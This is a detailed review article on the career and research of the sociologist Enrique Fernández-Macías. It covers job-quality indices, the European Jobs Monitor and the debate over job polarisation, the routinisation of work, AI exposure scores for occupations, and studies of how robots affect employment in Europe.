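# The career and work of Enrique Fernández-Macías at Eurofound and the Joint Research Centre

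## Career from Salamanca to Seville and early work on job quality

Enrique Fernández-Macías is a Spanish economic sociologist who studies how technology, institutions and economic structures shape work. He coordinates a small team on employment and skills in Seville at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service. Before that he spent several years at Eurofound, the EU agency in Dublin that studies living and working conditions to inform policymakers, employers and unions.

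Most of his recent research concerns digital technology. Fernández-Macías separates three ways it affects work: automation, where machines replace human labour; digitisation, where digital tools enter work processes; and platformisation, where digital platforms and algorithms coordinate and control what workers do. He works mostly with surveys and statistics that cover many European countries, so he can check whether a trend that economists attribute to technology appears everywhere or only under certain national institutions. His most cited works in EconPapers' *Details about Enrique Fernandez-Macias*, an index that counts citations within economics, include a 2020 paper on which jobs people could do from home during the pandemic (58 citations), a 2011 book on job quality (46) and a 2020 paper on whether robots destroy jobs (43). In 2026 he argued that AI systems cannot fully replace human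 workers because they have no agency.

### Posts and institutions

Fernández-Macías says on his website that he took a doctorate in economic sociology at the University of Salamanca and taught there for a few years, then worked at Eurofound and later at the JRC. He gives no dates and mentions no first degree. Other documents supply some of the dates, which show a less simple sequence.

In his doctoral thesis, *Changes in the structure of employment and job quality in Europe 1995-2007*, Fernández-Macías recalls spending a few months of 2001 in the sociology department of the University of Wisconsin-Madison. There he learned a method for studying changes in employment from Erik Olin Wright and Rachel Dwyer, two sociologists who had refined it using American data. He joined Eurofound in Dublin in 2005, and the thesis, dated February 2010, came directly from a project he coordinated for the agency.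 His advisers at Salamanca were Rafael Muñoz de Bustillo, an economist, and Modesto Escobar, who taught him most of his statistics.

He published both work with Salamanca colleagues and Eurofound reports in 2007, and was still doing so in 2013 and 2014. In 2008 he published a Eurofound report on employment growth in the EU and a book with Muñoz de Bustillo on part-time work in Spain. It is unclear whether he held a university post in those years or went on writing with former colleagues. A paper from August 2014 still gives his affiliation as Eurofound. He had probably moved to Seville by 2018, when the first JRC reports under his name appeared, though he also lists four Eurofound reports from that year. Reports often appear well after the work is done, so publication years don't establish when he was appointed.

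Neither employer is a university. Eurofound, which the Council of the European Communities set up in 1975, supplies knowledge for social and employment policy. Eurofound's *Employment status and job quality* (2019) describes it as a tripartite agency, meaning that governments, employers and trade unions all help run it. Eurofound also conducts the European Working Conditions Survey, which is based on interviews with workers across the continent about their jobs. The JRC supplies research to the Commission. Its publications do not necessarily state the Commission's position, and Fernández-Macías attached a similar disclaimer about Eurofound to the 2014 paper. According to CEPR, a European network of economists that has published his columns, he coordinates the Employment and Skills team in Seville and develops its research programme on automation, digitisation and platformisation.

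Fernández-Macías has published nearly everything with co-authors, who have changed as he moved between employers. His co-authors from Salamanca are the applied economists Muñoz de Bustillo and José-Ignacio Antón. Antón also worked with him on the JRC's robot studies. His closest colleagues at Eurofound were John Hurley, whom Eurofound lists as a senior research manager for employment, and Donald Storrie, who coordinated the agency's employment unit. Storrie also took over the project behind the thesis when the unit that first backed it disappeared. With Hurley and Storrie he developed the European Jobs Monitor, which tracks which jobs grow and which shrink. Martina Bisello joined later Jobs Monitor reports and built a classification of work tasks with him. At the JRC, he worked with Annarosa Pesole on surveys of platform workers, and with Ignacio González-Vázquez on telework and algorithmic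 management (the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work). Sergio Torrejón Pérez, a sociologist who had written a thesis on job structures in Spain and visited Eurofound as a researcher, joined the JRC in May 2019, according to his JRC staff page.

### Doubts about job satisfaction

In Lisbon in spring 2000, EU governments set "more and better jobs" as an aim for the decade. Statistical offices could count jobs, but there was no agreed way to measure their quality. In his thesis, Fernández-Macías starts by defining job quality broadly, as the effect that having and doing a job has on the worker's well-being. This definition covers pay, security, hours, autonomy, danger and much else, but does not specify how to combine them.

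Muñoz de Bustillo and Fernández-Macías (2005), in *Job satisfaction as an indicator of the quality of work*, examined the simplest way to measure job quality, which is to ask workers how satisfied they are. The method is attractive because it takes only one question and lets workers weigh the different aspects of their jobs by their own priorities.

Reported job satisfaction depends on more than the job, because people judge their work against what they expected and what else they could have got, and they adapt to what they have. A cleaner who never hoped for anything better may report the same satisfaction as a lawyer disappointed at not making partner. A country's average could also hold steady while conditions got worse, if expectations fell too. Satisfaction scores may still be useful for other purposes, such as predicting who will quit, but they are an unreliable basis for comparing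 jobs.

The two authors and their colleagues later had a related problem with their own index, which included a few questions about how workers experience their work, such as whether it feels meaningful. By 2014 they had removed most of that component because its scores varied very little between workers and it fitted badly with a model of objective conditions. These were not strictly satisfaction questions, so this is only indirect support for the 2005 doubts.

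### An index with five dimensions

If job satisfaction is a poor measure of job quality, the alternative is to measure the features of the job and combine them. In *Indicators of Job Quality in the European Union*, written for the European Parliament, Muñoz de Bustillo and Fernández-Macías (2009) reviewed existing attempts to do this. According to Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, the study assessed the strengths and weaknesses of each set of indicators and made suggestions on the need for a European set.

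Two years later, with Antón and Fernando Esteve, they published *E pluribus unum*, a critical survey for academic readers (Muñoz de Bustillo, Fernández-Macías and colleagues, 2011). It started from the growing concern in Europe that there was no established, comparable measure of job quality to set beside the usual employment figures. *Composite Indicators to Measure Quality of Working Life in Europe*, a later review, counted 19 indicators or systems of indicators in the survey and found that there was still no general agreement on a definition or a measure.

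In the book *Measuring more than money*, Muñoz de Bustillo, Fernández-Macías and the same two colleagues (2011) proposed their own index, the Job Quality Index (JQI), which has five dimensions. They aimed to go beyond the monetary factors that mainstream economics usually confines itself to.

| Dimension | Weight | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 20% | Wages, adjusted for price differences between countries |
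| Intrinsic quality of work | 20% | Skills and autonomy (10%); the worker's experience of the job, such as meaning and social support (10%) |
| Employment quality | 20% | Contractual stability (10%); development opportunities (10%) |
| Health and safety | 20% | Physical risks (15%); psychological risks (5%) |
| Work-life balance | 20% | Duration, scheduling and flexibility of working time (15%); intensity of work (5%) |

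Each worker in the survey gets a score from 0 to 100 on each dimension. Within a dimension the authors take an ordinary average of the elements. Across dimensions they take a geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and then takes the fifth root:

JQI = (X₁ × X₂ × X₃ × X₄ × X₅)^(1/5)

This penalises jobs with uneven scores. A worker who scores 60 on all five dimensions gets an index of 60, while one who scores 90 on three and 15 on two has the same ordinary average but an index of only about 44. High pay can partly make up for danger or insecurity, but each further point lost takes more pay to offset as the weak dimension approaches zero. The index also depends on proportional changes, so raising safety from 20 to 22 increases it by the same percentage as raising safety from 80 to 88.

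The index has to be calculated for each worker to mean much, because one that combined national averages could not distinguish a country where low pay and physical danger affect the same people from one where they affect different people. Individual scores also make it possible to compare women with men, or young workers with old ones, and to measure how unequally good jobs are distributed within a country.

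### Job quality between 2000 and 2010

In *Job quality in Europe in the first decade of the 21st Century*, Fernández-Macías, Muñoz de Bustillo and Antón (2014) applied a revised version of the index to the 2000, 2005 and 2010 rounds of the Working Conditions Survey, with results for each of the 15 countries that made up the EU before 2004. They had to leave out pay because the survey had recorded earnings differently in each round. They gave the remaining four dimensions a weight of 25% each.

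The Scandinavian countries, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom ranked highest, and the Mediterranean countries and France lowest. The order hardly changed over the decade. The index for the 15 countries together rose from 56.8 to 58.0. The plain average of the four dimension scores in 2000 was 62.4, so the penalty for jobs with uneven scores lowered the index by more than five points. Spain, Ireland, Portugal and Finland improved consistently and by a statistically significant amount, with Spain up 11%. According to the paper, every country ended the decade higher than it began, but its detailed breakdown shows declines of less than a point in Denmark and Germany.

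This result was surprising for a decade that ended in a severe recession, and much of the paper is devoted to explaining it. Perhaps the worst jobs had vanished, which would raise the average without making anyone's job better. Something like this did happen in Spain, where temporary employment fell by 1.34 million between 2007 and 2009. The paper therefore splits the change in the index into the effect of the changing mix of occupations and sectors, the effect of changes in quality within that mix, and an interaction between the two. The changing mix contributed to the rise, but quality within it also improved on three of the four dimensions and fell only marginally on health and safety.

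A more serious limit is that most of the 2010 interviews took place in the first quarter of the year, before the most radical labour market reforms in the countries that the crisis hit hardest. The finding therefore covers only the first phase of the crisis. The samples are also small, at about 1,000 workers in most countries, enough for a national average but too few for reliable figures on particular occupations within a country.

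Monotony, repetitive movements and work intensity also got worse in most countries, but the index total stayed stable because shorter hours and a shift towards more skilled occupations offset these losses. Fernández-Macías and colleagues suggest that workers may give more weight to what has got worse than to what has got better. They sensibly advise reading the individual indicators alongside the total, though this gives up part of the purpose of having a single number.

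### The choice of weights

The standard objection to any index of this kind is that its weights are a matter of choice. No theory of work establishes that health and safety deserves exactly as much weight as pay, or that work intensity deserves a quarter as much as either. A trade unionist and an employer could each pick weights that supported the conclusion they wanted.

The authors replied in the book by recalculating the index with a weight of 40% on one dimension and 15% on each of the other four, then comparing the resulting country rankings. The rankings correlated very highly, and few countries changed places.

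This is a good answer to a narrower question than the objection raises. Country rankings will stay much the same under different weights if countries that do well on one dimension tend to do well on the others. Individual jobs need not follow that pattern. A hospital nurse may have skilled, secure work and terrible hours, so her ranking depends a good deal on the weight given to hours. Trends over time also depend on the weights when some components rise as others fall.

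Besides the weights, the method of combining scores also matters. For physical risks, the original index used the worst of each worker's eight scores, which its authors later thought made jobs look too bad. Francis Green and Tarek Mostafa, who measured job quality for Eurofound in 2012, averaged all the risks. Fernández-Macías and colleagues thought this made jobs look too good, since nobody can be exposed to every hazard all the time. The 2014 version of the index takes an approach between the two.

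Green and Mostafa's study also departed from the Salamanca approach in a more basic way, even though Fernández-Macías was then working at Eurofound. It kept separate indices for earnings, prospects, intrinsic job quality and working time. Parent Thirion, who worked on the survey at Eurofound, explained that the aim was to have as few indices as possible without losing information or obscuring the results. Separate indices avoid the need to decide how much safety is worth in pay, but they don't show whether a job with better pay and worse hours is better overall.

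Sorting all the jobs in an economy from worst to best requires a single scale. In *Assessing recent employment shifts in Europe using a multidimensional job quality indicator*, Hurley, Fernández-Macías and Muñoz de Bustillo (2012) used a combined measure of job quality to study which kinds of jobs Europe had been adding before the crisis.

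## The European Jobs Monitor and the study of tasks at Eurofound

The European Jobs Monitor sorts jobs in this way for whole countries. Ordinary employment statistics show how many people have gained or lost work. Researchers on the Monitor also ask whether the growth was in well-paid, mid-paid or badly paid jobs.

The economist Joseph Stiglitz first proposed the approach in the United States. Fernández-Macías learned it from Wright and Dwyer, then adapted it to Europe between 2006 and 2008 with colleagues at Eurofound and researchers from the Vienna Institute for International Economic Studies and Applica, a Brussels consultancy.

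### How the Monitor works

The unit of analysis is the job, defined as one occupation in one sector, such as engineers in wood manufacturing. The method has four steps.

1. Researchers build a table for each country with sectors along one side and occupations along the other, and fill it with employment figures from the EU Labour Force Survey. The thesis used 60 sectors and 28 occupations. According to Eurofound's *European Jobs Monitor*, the current version has 23 broader sectors and 43 occupations. That makes 989 possible jobs, of which between about 400 and 800 have any workers in a given country.
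2. They rank the jobs in each country, usually by average hourly wage. Two other rankings use the average education of the people in each job and an index of job quality.
3. They cut the ranked list into five groups, each holding as close as possible to 20% of workers in a base year. Every job then stays in its group for the whole period.
4. They count how many workers each fifth gained or lost and draw the result as five bars, which they can split further by sector, sex or type of contract.

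In this invented example, a country starts with 1,000 workers, 200 in each fifth, and adds 100 jobs over ten years. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| Fifth of jobs, by wage | Workers at the start | Net change with upgrading | Net change with polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest paid | 200 | −10 | +35 |
| Second | 200 | 0 | +5 |
| Middle | 200 | +15 | −10 |
| Fourth | 200 | +35 | +10 |
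| Highest paid | 200 | +60 | +60 |

Total growth and growth in the best-paid fifth are the same in both cases. With upgrading, the bars rise steadily from left to right. With polarisation, they form a lopsided U because the lowest-paid jobs grow while the middle shrinks. Fernández-Macías found that real European countries also differed mostly in the middle and at the bottom of the chart, while the top looked similar nearly everywhere.

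The method puts each job entirely in one fifth, and some jobs are very large, so the fifths can differ in size. Building workers in construction alone made up 4.48% of EU employment, and in Sweden the fourth fifth was clearly smaller than those on either side. Because jobs never change group, the charts also do not show when a job's pay or conditions have got worse.

### A variety of patterns, 1995 to 2007

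By the late 2000s many economists thought that computers were reducing the share of mid-wage jobs. According to their theory, routine-biased technical change, computers replace people in routine tasks, help people who do complex mental work, and make little difference to manual or personal services such as cleaning and care. If routine jobs are in the middle of the wage scale, the middle should shrink relative to both ends. Since rich countries use much the same technology, this should happen in all of them.

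In *Job Polarization in Europe?* (2012), published in *Work and Occupations*, Fernández-Macías argued that job polarization was not pervasive in Europe between 1995 and 2007. He found several different patterns of change instead. In his thesis, which covers the same years, he sorted 23 countries by the shape of their wage charts.

| Pattern by wage | Countries |
|---|---|
| Polarisation | Netherlands, France, Cyprus, Slovakia, Hungary |
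| Polarisation with stronger growth at the top | Germany, Belgium, Ireland, United Kingdom, Slovenia |
| Upgrading | Finland, Luxembourg, Sweden, Denmark, Italy |
| Upgrading with strong growth in the middle | Spain, Greece, Portugal, Czech Republic |
| Hard to classify | Austria, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania |

Fernández-Macías finds that upgrading was the most common pattern, since the best-paid jobs grew most in nearly every country. He finds almost no evidence for the older fear that technology degrades work across the board, with Estonia the only clear candidate. Nearly every country looks more like a case of upgrading when jobs are ranked by education instead of wages, and even more so when they are ranked by working conditions other than pay. In France, for example, job growth was polarised by wage but showed upgrading by working conditions.

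The changes were also modest in most countries. Spain added a huge number of jobs, but they were spread so evenly that its wage structure changed little over the period. Luxembourg's wage structure changed far more, even though it added fewer jobs.

If technology is similar everywhere but the patterns differ, national factors must play a part. According to FEPS's *Job polarisation has increased inequality across Western Europe*, a think-tank report that summarises the 2012 article, Fernández-Macías saw a clear trend towards polarisation in continental Europe and thought labour market deregulation was the most likely cause.

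### The dispute with Goos, Manning and Salomons

The article's title is that of a 2009 paper by the labour economists Maarten Goos, Alan Manning and Anna Salomons, with a question mark added. They had used a very similar method over nearly the same years and reported polarisation in all 15 EU countries they studied except Portugal. In a 2014 paper, they documented pervasive polarisation in 16 Western European countries between 1993 and 2010 and built a model in which routine-biased technical change and offshoring account for much of it.

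The two sides met in Salamanca in July 2009 and exchanged data. Fernández-Macías could reproduce his own results with the other side's data, so the data do not explain the disagreement. He traces it to two choices of method.

One difference is that Goos and colleagues ranked jobs in all 15 countries by British wages from 1994, while Fernández-Macías ranked them by wage separately in each country. This can matter because teachers, for example, are in the best-paid fifth of jobs in most of Europe but in the second-lowest fifth in Greece, so a British ranking counts a new teaching post in Athens as a top job. Goos replied that comparing countries properly requires a single scale, which is reasonable because "good job" would otherwise mean something different in each country. Fernández-Macías used a common ranking himself for EU totals. But by his own account, using British wages made the results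 only slightly more polarised.

The grouping of jobs matters more. Goos and colleagues divided 21 occupations into good, middling and bad jobs, but the middling group held almost half of all employment and the bad group less than a quarter. Fernández-Macías used their published EU figures to rearrange the occupations into three groups of roughly equal size.

| Group | Original starting share | Original change | Regrouped starting share | Regrouped change |
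|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good jobs | 28.8% | +7.8 | 34.3% | +7.6 |
| Middling jobs | 49.0% | −9.0 | 33.6% | −5.4 |
| Bad jobs | 22.3% | +1.2 | 32.2% | −2.2 |

The bottom group goes from growing to shrinking, mainly because it now includes machine operators and assemblers, a large and declining occupation that Goos and colleagues had placed in the middle group. The middle still shrinks more than the bottom, so some polarisation remains, but it is much weaker.

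Fernández-Macías also thought that his opponents had played down the upgrading in their own results. He treated the original changes as growth rates and said that good jobs grew eight times as fast as bad ones. This seems to be a slip, because the three changes add up to zero and so must be percentage-point changes in each group's share of employment. Relative to their starting sizes, the share of good jobs rose by about 27% and the share of bad jobs by about 5.5%. The ratio is therefore nearer five, which still supports his point.

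The regrouping is strong evidence for the EU as a whole but weaker evidence for individual countries. The 2009 paper did not publish its occupational figures by country, so Fernández-Macías could only suspect that uneven groups had inflated polarisation at that level too. His own table puts ten of 23 countries under some form of polarisation, including Germany, France and the United Kingdom. The two sides are closer on the facts than their conclusions suggest. They disagree partly over what to call a country where the top grows fastest, the bottom grows a little and the middle shrinks. In *Global shifts in the employment structure*, Torrejón Pérez, Fernández-Macías and Hurley (2024) concede that the field has no agreed definition of polarisation or upgrading. They add that some studies leave out agriculture or the public sector, which tends to hide upgrading.

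### Does the decline of routine work explain polarisation?

Some European countries did polarise, and technology might still be the reason. Fernández-Macías and Hurley (2014) tested this for 1995–2007 in *Drivers of recent job polarisation and upgrading in Europe* by scoring jobs on their tasks. They used the routine and cognitive content of jobs (the latter being how much a job involves processing information) to capture technology. For globalisation, they used direct international trade and how easily firms could move the tasks abroad.

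Fernández Macías and Hurley published the academic version of this work in 2017 as *Routine-biased technical change and job polarization in Europe*. They found the concept of routine in the existing literature hard to define and measure, so they built their own task measures.

The theory depends on mid-paid jobs being the most routine, so that computers that replace routine work destroy mostly those jobs. If jobs instead become steadily less routine as pay rises, the same computers will destroy mostly the worst-paid jobs, and the result will be upgrading.

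Fernández-Macías and Hurley found that jobs with a lot of routine grew more slowly than others, as the theory of routine-biased technical change predicts, but that this pushed countries towards upgrading. Jobs heavy in information processing were better paid and grew faster, which also contributed to upgrading. In practice, the effects of routine-biased technical change were therefore much like those predicted by the older theory that technology simply favours skilled workers.

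Offshoring explained polarisation a little better. Jobs that require little social interaction are easier to move abroad and often sit in the middle of the scale, and in some countries they were more closely linked to polarisation than routine jobs were. Technology and trade still left much of the polarisation unexplained. The 2014 report therefore points to labour market policies and institutions as possible explanations, but notes that these are much harder to test.

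That last step is the weakest. Ruling out two causes doesn't establish a third, and migration or the growth of women's employment could also explain the result. The negative result is firmer, though it depends on what counts as routine. Bookkeeping follows explicit rules that a computer can execute, so an economist may call it highly routine even if the bookkeeper finds the work varied. Measures that emphasise rules will probably rate middle-paid office jobs as more routine than measures that emphasise repetition do, and so give the theory more support.

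### Later results in Europe and beyond

The financial crisis brought polarisation to much of Europe. Eurofound (2013) found that a large proportion of the jobs lost in the recession were mid-paid ones in manufacturing and construction. Looking at a longer period, Eurofound's *Upgrading or polarisation?* (2015) found that Germany and the UK had been polarising since the early 1980s, while Ireland, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland had mostly been upgrading since the 1970s. The loss of industrial jobs tended to polarise employment everywhere, but countries differed because different kinds of service jobs grew in each.

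More recent figures point to upgrading. EU employment grew by nearly 17 million between 2011 and 2024, and according to Eurofound, 12.8 million of the increase was in the best-paid fifth of jobs. Between 2019 and 2024, the lowest-paid fifth lost 2.4 million jobs.

Torrejón Pérez, Fernández-Macías and Hurley then extended the method beyond Europe. Their edited volume, *Global Trends in Job Polarisation and Upgrading* (2025), compares 17 developed and developing economies. National specialists wrote the chapters on most countries outside Europe. The three editors had set out the overall comparison in their 2024 report.

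Upgrading was again the most common pattern. In the 2024 report, Torrejón Pérez and colleagues found consistent long-term polarisation only in France, South Korea and the United States. This line of research began in the United States, which now looks like an exception. Canada, Russia, India and the four Latin American countries all shifted towards better-paid jobs, some with strong growth in the middle as well. In Chile, though, growth favoured low-paid jobs until 2009 and better-paid ones afterwards.

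Services again help to explain the differences. Private services add jobs at both ends of the wage scale, from cleaning to consultancy, while public services mostly add well-paid jobs, such as teaching and medicine. South Korea is the main exception, with many low-paid public jobs. In the eight European countries, women's employment grew most in well-paid jobs, while men's growth was more polarised, particularly from 2008. In the volume's final chapter, *Conclusions*, Hurley, Fernández-Macías and Torrejón Pérez (2025) give technology a central role but treat trade, institutions and social change as crucial too, a softer position than that of the 2017 article.

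Torrejón Pérez and colleagues call their evidence fully comparable, which is too strong. The Mexican team ranked jobs by years of education because it did not use wages, and the thesis had found that education rankings tend to show more upgrading. The South Korean team used only very broad occupational categories, and the American one left out the self-employed. China is missing, although it has nearly a quarter of the world's workers and much of its manufacturing.

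Results can also shift within Europe. Ireland partly polarises between 1995 and 2007 in the thesis, but upgrades between 1997 and 2007 in the 2024 report, which also uses broader sectors. Four of the eight European countries (France, Italy, Spain and the Czech Republic) polarised between 2011 and 2019, though only mildly in Italy and Spain. The finding that there is no universal pattern is secure, but the classification of any one country is less certain.

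### What people do at work and how they do it

The Jobs Monitor records how many people work in each job, but not how the work within a job changes. It counts a bank clerk in 1995 and a bank clerk in 2015 as having the same job, even if the first handled cash and the second sold insurance from a script. To study such changes, Fernández-Macías and Bisello turned to tasks, the units of activity that make up an occupation.

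They began with the 2016 Jobs Monitor report, *What do Europeans do at work?*, written with Hurley, and published the full taxonomy in 2022 in the journal *Social Indicators Research*. Fernández-Macías describes the taxonomy as an attempt to capture both what people do at work (the content) and how they do it (the tools they use and the methods by which employers organise the work).

| Part of the taxonomy | Main categories | Examples |
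|---|---|---|
| Content | Physical | Strength, dexterity |
| Content | Intellectual | Processing text and numbers, solving problems |
| Content | Social | Serving, selling, teaching, managing |
| Methods | Work organisation | Autonomy, teamwork, routine |
| Tools | Technology | Machines, digital devices |

The content of an insurance seller's job in a call centre is mostly social (selling and serving customers), with some intellectual work in reading policies and working out premiums, and almost nothing physical. The methods involve little autonomy and a lot of routine, since software selects the next call and the worker follows a script. The tools are a computer and a headset. An independent insurance broker does work with much the same content but decides whom to call and what to say. A classification based on content alone would treat the two jobs as nearly identical.

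Bisello and Fernández-Macías classify routine as a method of work, so the same task can become more or less routine when a manager reorganises it. Economists who write about automation usually treat routine as a type of task, alongside manual and cognitive tasks. Fernández-Macías and colleagues at the JRC later used tasks to estimate which occupations AI might affect.

### Fewer routine jobs, more routine work

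Bisello and Fernández-Macías treated routine as a method of work, which allowed them to ask whether work was becoming more routine within jobs. In *Fewer routine jobs but more routine work*, a short article from September 2016, they reported that routine jobs had declined while workers in most types of jobs, including highly skilled ones, described more routine in their work. They returned to the subject with two co-authors in a 2023 article, *Routinization of work processes, de-routinization of job structures*.

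The two trends are compatible, because average routine depends both on which jobs people have and on how routine each job is. If s is a job's share of employment and r its routine score, the average is the sum of s × r over all jobs, and its change splits exactly into two parts:

Change in average routine = Σ (change in s × average r) + Σ (average s × change in r)

The averages on the right are of the values at the start and end of the period. The first sum measures the effect of people moving between jobs, and the second measures change within jobs.

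In another example with invented numbers, half the workers in an economy are machine operators with a routine score of 80 and half are professionals with a score of 30, so the average is 55. If operators fall to 40% of the workforce and nothing else changes, the average drops to 50. But if the professionals' score also rises to 38, because they spend more time on standard forms and targets, the average is 54.8. Someone who looked only at the mix of jobs would see the drop to 50 and conclude that routine work was declining.

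Bisello and Fernández-Macías found that work had become more routine in most types of jobs. This conflicts with the simplest account of automation, in which computers take over the routine parts of each job and leave people with less routine work. One plausible reason is that software often needs standard inputs, so a doctor or social worker who once wrote free-form notes now fills in fixed fields.

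The evidence comes from workers' own reports, and people may have become quicker to call their work routine, much as expectations affect answers about job satisfaction. The jobs are also broad categories, so some of the apparent change within a job may come from a different mix of people doing it. Neither problem obviously explains why reports of routine rose in so many kinds of work, both skilled and unskilled.

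Bisello and Fernández-Macías cautiously infer that if new technology and management methods are making more work routine, they may be preparing that work for later automation. On this view, a job's current routine score is a poor guide to how safe it is from automation, because employers can standardise a task first and automate it afterwards.

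## Research at the Joint Research Centre on AI, robots and algorithmic management

The JRC began a research programme on technology and work in 2017, when some researchers were predicting that computers would soon destroy jobs on a large scale. Fernández-Macías set out the programme's framework a year later in a paper for Eurofound. *Work in the Digital Era* (Fernández-Macías, González Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) reviews the results so far.

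### The three-part framework

Automation, digitisation and platformisation can all happen in one warehouse. A machine that carries shelves to the workers automates some of their walking. Handheld scanners digitise the work by recording each item picked as data. If software uses that data to assign tasks, set shifts or rank the workers, the warehouse has platformised.

Automation mainly affects which occupations grow. Digitisation affects nearly every job, and it made large-scale telework possible. Fernández-Macías and colleagues estimated in 2020 that 37% of EU employees could work from home. Platformisation began with gig work, which he and Pesole measured in the COLLEEM surveys, but he thinks its spread to ordinary workplaces matters more.

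The framework borrows from the economic historians Chris Freeman and Carlota Pérez, who count five technological revolutions since about 1770. In each one, investors put large sums into a new technology, a financial crisis follows, and the technology spreads through the whole economy until its possibilities run out. Fernández-Macías and colleagues place the digital revolution near the end of this cycle. They leave open whether AI will start a new cycle or is a late product of the old one, and in 2025 they thought current approaches to AI might be showing early signs of exhaustion. That suspicion now looks wrong, because AI models have kept improving quickly. If AI does start a new cycle, the effects of earlier digital technology are a weaker guide to its effects.

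### Scoring occupations for AI exposure

The programme's first detailed work on AI came before chatbots were widely used. *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole et al., 2021), which Fernández-Macías wrote with five others, scored 119 occupations on how far the abilities they use overlap with the abilities that AI researchers are working on.

Researchers use standard tests called benchmarks, such as playing the board game Go, to compare AI systems. These tests are very different from the tasks people do at work, so Fernández-Macías and his colleagues could not match jobs to AI directly. Instead, they linked both work tasks and benchmarks to 14 cognitive abilities, such as planning, communication and visual processing.

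1. They measured how much each occupation involves 59 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, using two surveys of workers and an American occupational database.
2. Six annotators marked which abilities each task absolutely requires, and a link counted if at least two of them agreed. All six thought that writing letters or e-mails requires comprehension and communication. The authors then worked out each ability's share of the total for each occupation, after averaging similar tasks so that topics with many survey questions would not dominate.
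3. AI specialists linked 328 benchmarks to the same abilities. The authors weighted each benchmark by how often it appeared in an archive of AI news, blog posts and research, which gave each ability a share of AI research.
4. For each occupation, they multiplied the two shares for every ability and added up the results.

Exposure of an occupation = Σ (ability's share of the occupation × ability's share of AI research)

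Here is an invented example with only three abilities.

| Ability | Share of AI research | Share of a clerk's work | Share of a cleaner's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Handling objects | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Understanding other people | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The clerk scores 0.42 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.47, and the cleaner 0.14 + 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.28. The authors publish the final scores as percentiles. An occupation at the 80th percentile is more exposed than most others, but this does not mean that AI could do 80% of its work.

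Electrotechnology engineers were the most exposed to AI, followed by database and network professionals and software developers. Street vendors were the least exposed, just below people who clean vehicles, windows and laundry. General office clerks were at the 80th percentile, and doctors and primary school teachers at the 71st. Exposure rose with wages, so the authors did not expect AI to shrink the middle of the labour market. AI might reduce wage inequality if it replaced workers, but they thought it more likely to make workers more productive, which might increase inequality.

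Exposure to AI is a poor measure of job security. Cashiers rank at only the 7th percentile, although supermarkets have been replacing them with self-checkout machines for years. The authors deliberately left out these machines because they do not need AI. A high score, meanwhile, may only mean that AI will become a useful tool in the job.

Some of the rankings are also sensitive to the annotators' judgements. Train drivers rank just above doctors, at the 72nd percentile. When the authors shifted the judgements by one standard deviation in each direction, doctors' rank barely changed, but train drivers moved to the 97th percentile in one case and the 25th in the other. The score correlates only weakly to moderately with three other exposure measures (0.31 to 0.46).

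The research counts look doubtful too. DRIVE, a small set of retinal photographs, has a higher average weight than ImageNet, the image collection that helped make deep learning famous. Go has the highest weight. The archive search may well have counted the ordinary words "drive" and "go" as mentions of the benchmarks. Tolan and colleagues checked their counts against Google searches and found a correlation of 0.43, but the Google results could contain the same error.

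### The 2026 update

The 2021 rankings use research activity from 2018, so they are now mainly of historical interest. *Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* (Casas, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 2024. Fernández-Macías is the second of six authors.

| | 2021 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| AI benchmarks | 328 | 352 |
| Cognitive abilities | 14 | 14 |
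| Work tasks | 59 | 108 |
| Occupations | 119 | 127 |
| Research activity covered | 2008–2018 | 2008–2024 |

Casas and colleagues found that exposure to AI had risen exponentially in every broad category of occupation. The recent surge in AI research mostly concerned abilities for dealing with ideas, such as comprehension and logical reasoning, which nearly all jobs use to some extent. Even so, skilled occupations were more exposed than elementary ones such as cleaning.

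The 2021 score could not have shown a general rise of this kind because it used each ability's share of AI research, and shares add up to 100% however much research there is. The new result probably reflects, at least in part, the growth of the AI literature. It shows that researchers have turned to abilities that most workers use, but it does not measure how many of those workers' tasks AI can now do.

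The main limit of this approach is that research activity is not the same as capability, as Tolan and colleagues acknowledged. Breakthroughs don't always come where researchers put in the most effort. Problems that AI has already solved also tend to attract less research, so an ability's weight could fall just as AI becomes good at it.

The OECD (2026) based its measure on what AI systems can currently do, and its results differed from the JRC's. It found AI closest to being able to do routine information processing and administrative work, and furthest from jobs that require contextual judgement, complex decisions and responsibility. Engineers and teachers, who are near the top of the JRC's 2021 ranking, do a good deal of work that requires such judgement and responsibility. The two measures capture different things, and the OECD's is the better guide to what employers could automate today.

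The JRC has not always kept the distinction clear. Dessart, Fernandez Macias and Gomez Gutierrez (2025), in *Anticipating the impact of AI on occupations*, state that AI has the largest impact on occupations such as engineers, administration professionals and teachers. The score cannot establish this because it includes no data on what has happened to people's jobs.

### Robots and employment in Europe

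Industrial robots have been in factories long enough for researchers to study their effects on jobs directly. The number of these robots in the EU quadrupled between 1995 and 2016, while manufacturing employment declined in many countries, so a connection seemed plausible.

David Klenert, Fernández-Macías and Antón compared European industries between 1995 and 2017 in *Do robots really destroy jobs?* (2022). They found a small but statistically significant positive association between robot use and total employment, and no evidence that robots reduced the share of low-skilled workers.

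A second study, which Antón led, compared regions between 1995 and 2015. It measured a region's exposure to robots from the industries it had in 1995 and the number of robots those industries later installed. For example, if 10% of workers in one region and 1% in another made cars in 1995, and carmakers then added 50 robots per 1,000 workers, the exposure from carmaking would be 5 robots per 1,000 workers in the first region and 0.5 in the second. Using the 1995 mix of industries prevents a region's later growth from affecting its measured exposure.

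Regions with more exposure to robots gained slightly more employment over the whole period. The effect was small and negative between 1995 and 2005, but positive between 2005 and 2015 in most versions of the analysis. Fernández-Macías says on his website that the evidence consistently shows no significant negative effect on employment, though these results are a little more mixed. Antón and colleagues also found that robots slightly favoured middle-wage jobs, the opposite of polarisation, but whether this finding was statistically significant depended on how they set up the model.

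Neither study shows that robots create jobs, and Fernández-Macías and colleagues warn against treating the association as causal. A carmaker with many orders, for example, is likely to buy robots and hire people at the same time. An industry that uses robots to win sales may also take jobs from less automated competitors elsewhere, and a comparison between industries would then make robots look better for employment than they are.

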